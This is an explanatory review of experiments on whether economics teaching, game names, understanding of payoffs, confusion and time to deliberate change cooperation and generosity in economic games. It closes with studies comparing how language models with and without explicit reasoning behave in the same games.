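Students choose their courses, so even researchers who follow them over time can mistake a change that would have happened anyway for an effect of the teaching. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing at random who reads an economics lesson. If they toss a coin to decide which of 200 students read about self-interest, both groups will have roughly the same mix of generous and selfish people. If the groups then differ in behavior by more than chance would explain, the lesson caused the difference.

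But most of these experiments end within an hour or so and measure behaviour minutes after the lesson, so they cannot show how long an effect lasts. Students may also guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. A student who has just read that rational people maximise their payments and then has to divide $20 with a stranger can easily guess what the experiment is about. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because only the students who read that lesson get the hint.

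### A short lesson in game theory

In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) tested 276 students at Santa Clara University in California. The students played an ultimatum game in both roles, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game. They then read a short lesson on a computer screen and played all the games again. They didn't learn any results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen task.

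Roughly a third of the students read a lesson on how to play such games. It said that economists assume all individuals are self-interested and try to maximise their payments, and it showed how to find the best move by considering each choice an opponent could make. The lesson worked through the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, explaining, for example, that the responder's dominant strategy in the ultimatum game is to accept any offer. It did not mention the dictator game or the public goods game, so any change in how students played those would show that they had applied the ideas themselves. Researchers have given language models similar lessons.

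A control group read about how economists describe games, including the number of players, their possible moves and the payments. The remaining students read about how people actually play, for instance that proposers in one experiment offered about 45% of their money on average.

| | Self-interest lesson, before → after | Control lesson, before → after | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer (of $20) | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 | −$3.45 |
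| Lowest offer accepted | $4.37 → $2.65 | $4.69 → $4.01 | −$1.19 |
| Dictator gift (of $20) | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.07 → $4.72 | −$1.43 |
| Defection in prisoner's dilemma | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% | +12 points |
| Public goods contribution (of $20) | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.83 → $6.45 | −$0.62 |

(The extra change in the lowest accepted offer does not quite match the averages beside it, probably because some students gave a clear minimum only once.)

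Students in the control group, who were taught nothing about self-interest, also defected more the second time, so the lesson accounts for only about half of the 23-point rise. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole rise to the lesson.

The effects on the ultimatum and dictator games are statistically significant. The effect on the prisoner's dilemma just misses the usual threshold (*p* = 0.055), but it is larger (16 points) and significant among students who answered all the comprehension questions about that game correctly. Ifcher and Zarghamee found no significant effect on the public goods game, where the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about $1.75 to a rise of 50 cents. They suggest that they may have had too few students to detect an effect, or that students could not see how to apply the lesson to a game with four players.

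The lesson clearly changed how students divided money, but its effect on cooperation is less certain because the evidence is weakest for the two games that are social dilemmas. Even in this prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator did not reduce the pair's total, since two cooperators earned $10 each and a lone defector took the whole $20.

Students who read about how people actually play hardly changed. If anything they became slightly less willing to accept low offers.

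### A change in preferences or a correct answer?

Ifcher and Zarghamee conclude that the assumption of self-interest is enough to change behaviour, even without any change in beliefs about other players. After the lesson, students moved towards the self-interest model both as dictators and as ultimatum responders, and neither role requires predicting what anyone else will do.

Students may have kept more money without caring any less about other people, because the lesson described how individuals "should make decisions" and they could have taken this as the correct answer. Keeping the money also did the recipient little harm. The experimenters paid for only one task in 13, so a gift that was $1.43 smaller cost the recipient about 11 cents on average.

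Some students seem to have applied a formula when making their ultimatum offers. Proposers who had read the self-interest lesson offered about $3 less than the control group but earned no more, because responders rejected 34% of their offers, compared with 15% of the control group's.

| After the lesson | Proposers earned | Their responders earned |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest lesson | $9.46 | $3.64 |
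| Control lesson | $9.73 | $7.27 |

Students might also have made low offers because they had come to expect responders to accept them, having just read that responders do best to accept any offer. A student who had only become greedier, and who accurately predicted how responders would react, would not have cut her offer so far.

Ifcher and Zarghamee tried to limit demand effects by putting the lessons on individual screens and keeping payments anonymous. Their lesson on actual behaviour is also a partial check on these effects, because it had the same heading about how to play. Students who read that lesson, which gave a figure of 45%, offered 40% of their money beforehand and 39% afterwards. So students did not copy every number they read, although a move from 40% to 45% would have been small and easy to miss.

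Before the games, students could donate up to $5 of their payment to a university fund. Those who gave at least $2 were also more generous in most of the games than those who gave nothing. The experiment would have been a better test if it had offered students a second chance to donate after the lesson, because this would have shown whether the lesson's effect extended beyond the games.

The lesson also affected students who had already studied economics or game theory. Before the lesson, 71% of those who had taken an economics course at the university defected in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 53% of those who had not. Those who had taken a course also gave about half as much to the fund as those who had not. Either selection or training could explain these gaps. Ifcher and Zarghamee compared the 43 students in the self-interest group who had studied economics or game theory with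 the 44 who had studied neither.

| Change after the self-interest lesson | Had studied economics or game theory | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | −$4.65 | −$3.48 |
| Lowest offer accepted | −$2.76 | −$0.97 |
| Dictator gift | −$1.63 | −$1.93 |
| Defection in prisoner's dilemma | +23 points | +23 points |
| Public goods contribution | −$0.84 | −$1.16 |

Only the difference in the lowest accepted offer is statistically significant. This pattern counts somewhat against the idea that a few minutes of reading produces a small version of a course's lasting effect. If earlier courses had already had that effect on these students, the reading should have had less left to change. The effect of those courses may have worn off, or the students may never have seen them as advice on how to treat a stranger. But the groups are small, so a moderate difference between them could have gone undetected.

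Ifcher and Zarghamee point out that ordinary classes may have "instructor demand effects" too. Students may treat self-interest as a recommendation because a lecturer with authority over them keeps assuming it. If so, a demand effect in the laboratory resembles part of what happens in a lecture hall. But a student who is trying to please a lecturer has no reason to keep acting selfishly once the lecturer cannot see it.

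### Attitudes to greed

Wang, Malhotra and Murnighan (2012), in *Economics Education and Greed*, randomly assigned 92 undergraduates who had never taken economics to read one of three short texts. The first praised self-interest, quoting the economist Walter Williams and Gordon Gekko, the corporate raider in the film *Wall Street*, with the word "greed" in the quotations changed to "self-interest". The second quoted the economist Paul Krugman on corporate fraud, and the third was about the economy of Malaysia. The students then rated how good, correct and moral greed is on ten-point scales.

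| Text | Average moral rating of greed |
|---|---|
| Praise of self-interest | 4.48 |
| Malaysia | 3.76 |
| Criticism of self-interest | 3.35 |

Wang and colleagues report a significant difference between students who read praise and students who read criticism. The criticism could have produced that difference by making its readers less tolerant of greed, so the comparison does not show that praise made anyone more tolerant. The Malaysia text is the better baseline, but Wang and colleagues do not report a test of praise against it. The averages, spreads and group sizes they report imply a *p*-value of about 0.12 for that test, so chance could easily explain the difference between those two groups.

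The texts did not significantly change how useful students thought greed was for business and society, or how many good things they could list about it. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the praise did not make students more positive about greed in every respect. Because the students only rated statements, the experiment provides no evidence about cooperation. Its evidence about attitudes is weak, since a film villain's speech is a poor stand-in for an economics course.

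Their other two studies did not assign economics at random. In one, students leaving a class chose between splitting $10 equally and keeping $9.25 of it. Among students who were not majoring in the subject of the class, 8 of 13 leaving an economics class kept the larger sum, compared with 1 of 13 leaving an education class. Selection could explain this difference, since the non-majors had chosen their courses, or the economics lecture may have put students in a businesslike frame of mind.

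### The name of the game

The name of a game can suggest that kind of frame. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published experiments in which people played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. The players were American college students in one experiment and Israeli trainee pilots in another. People who knew the players, such as the trainees' flight instructors, predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. From the first round onwards, the name affected cooperation far more than the predictors had expected.

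*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews this experiment and its successors. The table lists the later studies that also compared a name suggesting community or teamwork with one suggesting finance or taxes. A positive number means people cooperated or contributed more under the communal name.

| Year | Game | Players | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
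| 2004 (the original) | Prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2009 | Public goods, one-shot | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma, one-shot | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2014 | Public goods, one-shot | 528 | +8.7 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma, one-shot | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma, one-shot | 204 | +10.7 |

The effect has partly replicated. The three largest follow-ups all found more cooperation under the communal name, but the gap was a quarter to about half the size of the original, and in the 2014 study it narrowly missed statistical significance. Studies that compared a special name with a neutral one found no significant effect. A business name may therefore have little effect by itself, and its contrast with a communal name may matter more.

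The 2023 paper adds an experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who played public goods games in groups of four. In a one-shot game, the game's name made no difference. Players contributed an average of 11.2 of their 20 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game. They then played ten more rounds, with new partners each time, and averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

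The gap in the repeated game is large, but each name was used in only two sessions. People who see low contributions tend to lower their own, so a few early free-riders could have lowered contributions throughout a session. The statistical test treated the players as if they had not influenced one another, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

Names probably work mainly by changing what players expect of each other. If everyone hears that they are playing the Wall Street Game, each may expect the others to defect. The 2012 study tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. The name made no difference in this version, which suggests that it had changed players' expectations rather than their preferences. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) likewise report framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the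 dictator game, where expectations matter less.

The self-interest lesson at Santa Clara reduced dictator gifts, so it must have had an effect that renaming a game does not, whether by changing students' preferences or by teaching them what a sensible person does.

### Economics words in a puzzle

Snir, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler cue in *Large Effects of Small Cues*. Students in Israel and the United States spent five minutes on a word-search puzzle. Some looked for words such as "inflation" and "monopoly", and others for neutral words such as "umbrella". In a second experiment, communal words such as "solidarity" replaced the economic ones.

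The students then imagined being vice president of a pest-control company whose profits had fallen in a recession. They had to recommend how many of its 196 workers with less secure jobs to keep. In the Israeli version, keeping 100 would bring the highest annual profit, 2 million shekels, and keeping all 196 would bring 0.4 million. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had used the same question in 2006 and found that economics students dismissed more workers than others.

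| Difference in workers kept | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Economic instead of neutral words | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| Communal instead of neutral words | +9.5 | +8.4 |
| Economics students compared with others, first experiment | −13.2 | −7.1 (not significant) |
| Economics students compared with others, second experiment | −12.2 | +2.6 (not significant) |

The words affected economics students about as much as others. Snir and colleagues conclude that context matters at least as much as the difference between economics students and everyone else. In Israel, the only country where that difference was significant in these two experiments, the effect of the words was slightly smaller than the difference between the groups, though we can't tell from the data which is really larger.

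The result helps explain why comparisons of economics students with others vary so much. If experimenters recruit economics students as they leave an economics lecture, as Snir and colleagues mostly did in Israel, the lecture may cause part of the gap between them and other students. Snir and colleagues checked this in a smaller group of students who had all just attended the same non-economics classes. The economics students among them still kept fewer workers, so the lecture is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

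The experiment is weaker evidence about selfishness than the paper's subtitle, *Priming Selfish Economic Decisions*, suggests. The imaginary vice president does not receive the extra profit, and the experimenters did not pay students according to their choices. A student who dismisses workers may believe that managers have a duty to the owners, or that a company with low profits could fail and everyone would lose their jobs. The question is also not a social dilemma, because the student gains nothing from either choice.

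Snir and colleagues told students that there was no right answer, and none of the words in the puzzle referred to dismissals. But students who have just searched for 15 economic terms may still guess that they are expected to answer the next question as an economist would. Some of the economic words may also have put students in a bad mood. When Snir and colleagues ran a small third experiment with more pleasant economic words, the effect was in the same direction but weaker. Nobody else appears to have repeated the puzzle experiment yet, which matters because many effects of subtle cues in psychology have disappeared when other laboratories tested them.

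### Lectures on ethics

In *Can ethics instruction make economics students more pro-social?*, Konow (2019) reports that students in economics classes gave more after teaching that stressed moral duty, but the teaching had no significant effect on their cooperation.

*Can Economic Ethics Be Taught?*, a working paper (Konow, 2014), gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Three introductory microeconomics classes with the same instructor each heard a different guest lecturer for about half an hour. One lecturer argued that people who serve the general interest do better in the long run than people who pursue their narrow self-interest. Another taught a method for finding the right course of action and urged students to follow it. The third talked about statistics. Students then played a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma for real money with anonymous partners from other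 classes.

| Lecture | Students | Dictator gift (of $10) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlightened self-interest | 29 | $3.90 | 48.3% |
| Moral duty | 28 | $4.32 | 42.9% |
| Statistics | 28 | $3.21 | 35.7% |

The only significant difference from the statistics lecture was that gifts were larger after the lecture on moral duty. Konow used a one-sided test for this comparison, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.065. The finding about cooperation is even less certain. Because the classes were so small, the effect of the lecture on enlightened self-interest could have been anywhere from a 13-point decrease in cooperation to a 38-point increase. The lack of a significant effect is therefore poor evidence that ethics teaching leaves cooperation unchanged.

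Konow also asked students to guess the average gift in their own class and paid them for accuracy. The guesses did not differ significantly between the three classes, so expectations about others' giving probably don't explain why the students who heard about moral duty gave more. Those students may have cared more about the recipients, or felt that keeping the money would look bad after a lecture on doing right. The regular instructor introduced the experimenter without mentioning the lecture, but students could still have connected the experiment with it.

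The assignment was also only roughly random. The university's registration system pushed many students into one class or another, and each lecture went to a whole class, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the results. The lecturers' likeability probably doesn't explain the results, since students found the statistician more likeable than either ethics lecturer.

### From minutes to years

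The Santa Clara experiment gives good evidence that a few minutes of reading can make students divide money more selfishly straight afterwards. The evidence for a short-term effect on cooperation in social dilemmas is suggestive. Whether such effects matter over a degree depends largely on how fast they fade, which these experiments did not measure. If a lesson lowered dictator gifts by $1.43 and half of the effect wore off each day, gifts would be only about 1 cent lower a week later, so the effects of weekly lessons would barely accumulate. If half wore off each week instead, the effects would accumulate until gifts were nearly $2.86 lower straight after class.

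Snir and colleagues expect the effects of cues like theirs to disappear quickly. That would fit the results of Girardi and colleagues, who found no discernible effect after a semester of microeconomics.

*Does studying ethics affect moral views?* (Konow, 2017) reports that mandatory philosophy classes also had little systematic effect on what students considered fair. In a similar study described in the 2014 working paper, students spent five weeks on theories of justice, and their answers differed significantly from those of students who had not taken the course on only one of 15 questions. Students who hear several competing theories may learn to describe them all without adopting any.

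A student who reads for ten minutes that everyone maximises their own payment may later learn, in a longer course, how reputation sustains cooperation or why free-riding leaves everyone worse off. Years of economics could undo the effect of the first lesson, or strengthen it if most of the student's friends and future colleagues have learned to expect selfishness from one another.

Researchers can sometimes study longer courses with random assignment. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) used the fact that Yale Law School assigns first-term students to instructors at random. The students played dictator games in which giving up a dollar could provide the other person with more or less than a dollar. Students whose instructors stressed economic ideas were more selfish than those whose instructors drew on the humanities, and they put more weight on the total amount of money and less on equality.

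These effects could work against each other in a social dilemma. Selfishness favours defecting, but contributing to a public good increases the group's total payoff, so a student who has learned to value efficiency has a reason to contribute. Students who become less generous in a dictator game therefore do not necessarily cooperate less in a public goods game.

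## Whether understanding the game or thinking longer lowers cooperation

An economics course may change students' values and their expectations of others, but it also teaches them to work out which choice pays most. If that skill alone lowers cooperation, people should contribute less to a common pot when they know more game theory, have just had the payoffs explained to them, or have had longer to think.

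### Exam marks and contributions

Dzionek-Kozłowska and Neneman (2021), in *Educated or Indoctrinated?*, compared 206 graduates' contributions in a public goods game with their marks on exam questions about game theory. They expected economics and management graduates to contribute less than other graduates, and those with high marks to contribute less than those with low marks. Instead, the economics and management graduates contributed more, and marks were not correlated with contributions.

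They used the same method with 286 undergraduates at the University of Lodz in *Are Economic Majors "Indoctrinated" by Their Education?* (2022). Students read in an online questionnaire that their department was organising a game to celebrate the end of exams. Each student would get 10 tokens, worth 1 złoty each in the campus cafés, and could put any number of them into a common fund. The university would double the fund and divide it equally. The game was made up, but students' comments suggest that they believed it was real.

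| | Economics, first year | Economics, second year | Other subjects, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 114 | 94 | 78 |
| Average contribution (of 10 tokens) | 4.72 | 4.65 | 6.31 |
| Correlation with game theory marks | −0.04 | −0.09 | – |
| Correlation with whole exam | −0.07 | −0.02 | – |

Economics students gave about 1.6 fewer tokens than the others, and second-years gave almost the same amount as first-years. Dzionek-Kozłowska and Neneman conclude that the gap comes from selection. But they collected their data between October and June, so some first-years may already have studied microeconomics for months.

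The correlations are tiny, but they do not rule out a moderate effect. Among second-years, a student whose game theory mark was one standard deviation above average gave about 0.3 fewer tokens than a student with an average mark. Because there were only 94 students, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 1 token, well over half the gap between economics students and the rest.

Exam marks are also a poor measure of training. Everyone on the course heard the same lectures, and a student who failed the questions on game theory may still have come away believing that everyone is selfish. Marks also reflect ability and effort. If abler students are more generous, their generosity could hide a harmful effect of what they learned. Marks based on only a few questions are an imprecise measure of knowledge. If half of the variation in marks were luck, a true correlation of −0.13 would appear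 as −0.09.

In these two studies, skill at finding the selfish answer, as measured by the marks, had little relation to choosing it. The most generous undergraduates were 13 mathematicians, who gave 72% of their tokens and presumably found the arithmetic easy.

### Contributions made by mistake

Some people who contribute in a public goods game may be making a mistake that a course in rational choice theory would correct. The selfish choice is to contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less, so a selfish player who misunderstands the game can err only by giving too much, which looks like cooperation.

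Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure how much cooperation comes from confusion and how much from kindness. Students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new partners each time. Each token was worth one cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to each of the five group members if the student contributed it. Some students played this standard game, while others played the same game but also learned after each round how their earnings ranked within the group.

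A third set of students received cash according to their rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner down to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best move, but the group could no longer gain by cooperating, because the total prize money was fixed. Andreoni therefore attributed any contributions from these students to confusion.

| Students who contributed something | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
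|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Standard game, students see their rank | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| Cash depends on rank | 65% | 20% | 7.5% |

Andreoni attributes at least a third of the cooperation in the standard game, averaged over the ten rounds, to confusion and at least 43% to kindness. The remaining 23% could be either, because it disappeared when students merely saw their rank, which may have helped them understand the game or made them want to win. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) points out that the uncertain part is larger in the second half of the game, at about 38%.

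Andreoni recruited all his students from intermediate economics classes. In the first round, 65% of those paid by rank still contributed, although contributing could not earn them anything. Studying economics had evidently not taught most of them to spot the dominant strategy in an unfamiliar game.

Houser and Kurzban measured confusion by replacing the other players with computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's generosity. Players contributed 28.6% of their money when grouped with computers and 52.8% when grouped with people. On these figures, confusion could account for a little over half of normal contributions.

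*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports a larger experiment at the University of Lausanne, in which confusion seems to account for even more. First, 616 people played one round with computers that chose at random. Of them, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. When they then played with real people, their average contribution started at 47% to 49% in the main treatments.

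Over the next nine rounds, some groups saw only their partners' contributions, while others saw only their own earnings. Players who understand the game can work out their earnings from their partners' contributions, so seeing the earnings as well should make no difference. But contributions fell from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only contributions, and from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only earnings. Contributions also fell faster when players saw both than when they saw contributions alone. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most players were selfish but confused, and contributed less as they learned that doing so earned them more.

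Giving money to a computer does not always mean that a player is confused, however. The average player lost only about 12 Swiss centimes by doing so, and may not have thought hard about it. At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should consider what others contribute. The answer is no, because keeping everything always earns the most. Of the 153 people who answered correctly, 75 had just given money to computers again. Some of them may have been following a habit of sharing.

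### How many players misunderstand?

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, report that people divide into the same types whether they play with computers or humans. Some match what the others give, and some give nothing. If players match a computer's contributions, matching a person's contributions is weak evidence that they care about fairness.

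Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave players extra training to reduce confusion and found that players then contributed significantly more with humans than with computers. The mix of player types also differed between the human and computer conditions. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that many of the trained players were still confused. The dispute is largely about how to test whether players understand the game.

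| Test of understanding | Share who misunderstood |
|---|---|
| Players say whether they fully understood the task | 2.8% |
| "If the others give 30, how much should you give to earn the most?" (trained players) | 2.5–4% |
| A similar question, put to 2,042 players in an earlier study | about 40% |
| "Does the amount that earns the most depend on what others give?" (trained players) | 74% |
| Much the same question in Lausanne | 75% |

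(The first figure comes from *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, and the next three from Strømland and colleagues. The questions are paraphrased.)

Strømland and colleagues argue that the stricter question identifies players who think their own choice can influence what others do in the same round. But some players who understand the game may also fail it because they misread the question. A player's earnings depend on what others give, even though the best choice does not, and people can easily confuse the two. The true share of confused players is probably between the extremes.

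It is also unclear why cooperation declines over repeated rounds. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games and found that the pattern of decline fits confused players learning which choices earn them more. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) found that simple learning could not produce the usual pattern, and concluded that cooperation and its decline are not purely a result of confusion.

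### Explaining that free-riding pays

A more direct approach is to explain the game to some players and not to others. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) did this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* with 93 undergraduates in Munich, who played in groups of three. About half read an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, that the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything, and that anyone who gave more than the others would end up with less than they did.

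Over ten rounds, students who had read the paragraph gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 points, and the others gave 9.1. The difference was not statistically significant, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain why people cooperate. Many people do keep contributing after being told that it costs them money, but the experiment was too small to show that the explanation had no effect. Its estimates are compatible with anything from a fall in contributions of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 11.

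The extra paragraph also may not have taught students much. Students who read it answered 81% of the comprehension questions correctly, against 75% for the others, and this difference was not significant either. A clearer explanation can greatly reduce mistakes. *Cooperation in public good games. Calculated or confused?* (Goeschl and Lohse, 2018) describes an experiment by the economists Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler in which a table of payoffs cut the share of people who gave money to computers from 60% to 15%.

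Confusion could in principle explain a large gap between economics students and others. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, subtracting what people gave to computers from what they gave to humans leaves 24.2%, close to the 20% that Marwell and Ames's economics students gave. A course that cleared up all confusion could therefore produce a similar gap without changing anyone's values.

That is an extreme case, because Andreoni's economics students were still confused and Marwell and Ames talked each of their high school students through the rules. Confusion also cannot explain smaller gifts in dictator games, such as those after the short lesson at Santa Clara.

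### Are quick decisions more cooperative?

People who understand the payoffs may still need time to take them into account. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), the psychologists David Rand and Joshua Greene and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate by habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, but that on reflection they notice it doesn't benefit them in a one-shot game with strangers. If this is right, a course that trains students to stop and calculate could make them less cooperative even if it taught them nothing new.

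*Follow the heart or the head?* explains that hurrying people should make them less cooperative if their instinct is to be selfish, and more cooperative if their instinct is to cooperate. Rand and colleagues had people play a four-person public goods game and required some to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. The hurried players contributed more.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new versions of this experiment, whose methods the laboratories had fixed in advance.

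| Extra contributions under time pressure (percentage points) | Original | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Only players who kept to the time limits | +15.3 | +10.4 |
| All players | +8.6 | −0.4 |

The effect disappeared when Bouwmeester and colleagues included every player in the analysis. About 66% of the players told to decide quickly took too long, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Excluding these players removes most of the first group but few of the second, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

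An invented example shows how this can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that a third of people decide quickly and give 60%, while the rest decide slowly and give 45%, whatever the time limit. The hurried and unhurried groups then both give 50% on average. If researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 60%, and time pressure seems to have increased giving by 10 percentage points.

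Counting everyone can also understate the effect of time pressure. If time pressure raised contributions by 9 points among the third who obeyed it and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 3 points. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) designed tests to deal with this problem, and their results support the original idea.

Other experimenters found no effect, or the opposite one. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) failed to replicate the original result. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that hurried players cooperated more when the game was presented as a competition, but not in the usual version. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (Capraro and Cococcioni, 2016), people under extreme time pressure tended to be selfish, which suggests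 that cooperating may take a moment's thought.

Goeschl and Lohse gave players seven seconds to decide and had each of them play with both humans and computers. Hurried players were significantly more likely to give nothing to other people. Time pressure did not make players more confused, as measured by gifts to the computers. It lowered contributions only among players who gave the computers nothing. These players seemed to understand the game, so their contributions were the most clearly deliberate, and they cooperated more when they had longer to think.

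Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have given the idea less support over time. Goeschl and Lohse report that Rand's own 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that relying on intuition raised cooperation by 4.2 percentage points on average, with large differences between studies. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a smaller effect, which was no longer significant when they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion instead of reason.

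Telling people to follow their feelings may make them more generous, but people may also take the instruction as a hint about what the experimenter hopes to see. There is little good evidence that simply having more time to think makes people less cooperative. Researchers have since tested a similar idea on language models by comparing their choices with and without written reasoning.

### Intelligence in repeated games

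All these time-pressure results concern games in which defecting pays more. When players expect to meet again, careful thought can favour cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave participants an intelligence test of visual puzzles, then had higher scorers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another and lower scorers do the same.

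Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the higher scorers came to cooperate almost all the time, while the lower scorers cooperated less. The gap grew because lower scorers were slightly but persistently less likely to cooperate after their partner had just cooperated, which gave their partners less reason to keep cooperating.

This can be a serious mistake. In the main version of the experiment, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. With the payoffs used earlier, if a player defected and their partner then defected in every later round, the player would gain 2 points immediately, but their expected total would fall from 12 points to 8.

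When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round, which makes cooperation less rewarding, the higher scorers no longer cooperated more than the lower scorers, so the higher scorers were not simply nicer people. Intelligence had a strong effect in games where a player could gain now but lose more later. Confusion therefore seems able to raise contributions in a one-shot game, where giving is a mistake for a selfish player, and to lower cooperation in a repeated game, where defecting is often a mistake.

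The experiment did not teach anyone game theory, and people who score well on intelligence tests may differ from others in ways that a course would not change. The experiment also complicates the idea that fast choices reveal instincts. In their 2014 working paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto and colleagues report that higher scorers eventually chose to cooperate almost instantly but took longer when they defected. By then, cooperating quickly was a habit they had formed by learning that it earned them more.

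## Language models with and without explicit reasoning

Experimenters can hurry people or slow them down, but they cannot control how much people think. With a language model, researchers can run the same prompt with and without written reasoning. In several experiments, written reasoning changed models' cooperation much more than extra time changed people's. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and have since been surpassed, so the results may not hold for current ones.

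### Adding steps to one model

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, a title borrowed from Rand and colleagues' study of time pressure, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether reasoning has a similar effect on models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the public goods game from the earlier example, in which four players have 100 points each and the pot doubles. GPT-4o could contribute all of its points or none.

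In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it chose straight away. The rate fell to around 40% when they had it write out five or six reasoning steps first, and to 33% with 15 steps. It also fell to about 40% when they asked GPT-4o to review its first answer and answer again.

These trials all used the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain the fall. But the steps may have given GPT-4o a new aim as well as making it think carefully. In an example from Li and Shirado, it clarified the objective, analysed cooperation, analysed defection and compared the outcomes. Its fifth step was "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest", although the prompt had not told it to maximize self-interest.

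GPT-4o's reasoning steps, like some economics courses, combined a method for finding the best action with an assumption about what to aim for. If the model adopts self-interest as its goal while reasoning, that goal may lower cooperation more than the reasoning itself does. Researchers could test this by having the model reason for just as long about what would be best for the group.

It was also unclear whether a selfish player should defect. To avoid end-of-game effects, Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was "uncertain". By the earlier calculation, a selfish player can do at least as well by contributing if the chance of another round is at least one third and the others would stop contributing after a defection. GPT-4o's reasoning steps therefore led it to the usual answer for a one-shot game, although it had not been told that the game was one-shot.

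### Comparing pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared five models without explicit reasoning, each with a reasoning version from the same developer. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials and the average share it gave away as dictator.

| Without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50% → 42% |
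| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50% → 10% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. The first three rows compare separate models. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by the same company have similar foundations, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December, and OpenAI may have changed much else in between. The last two rows are better controlled because each compares a single model with its extended thinking off and on. In the prisoner's dilemma, extended thinking lowered cooperation by 4 percentage points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 100 points, to zero, in Qwen3-30B.

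DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even when it wasn't asked to reason explicitly. It may have reasoned anyway, as models of this kind sometimes do. It may also have learned in training to defect in games like this one.

Gifts in the dictator game suggest that most of the reasoning models were not simply selfish. Four of the five gave between 28% and 42% of their points, about as much as people typically give or more. DeepSeek-R1 gave more than a quarter of its points to a partner who could do nothing in return, yet it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. It may have predicted that its partner would defect, or treated the dilemma as a puzzle with a known solution.

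Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. Li and Shirado let the models spend their own points to take points from a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more often than the versions without explicit reasoning.

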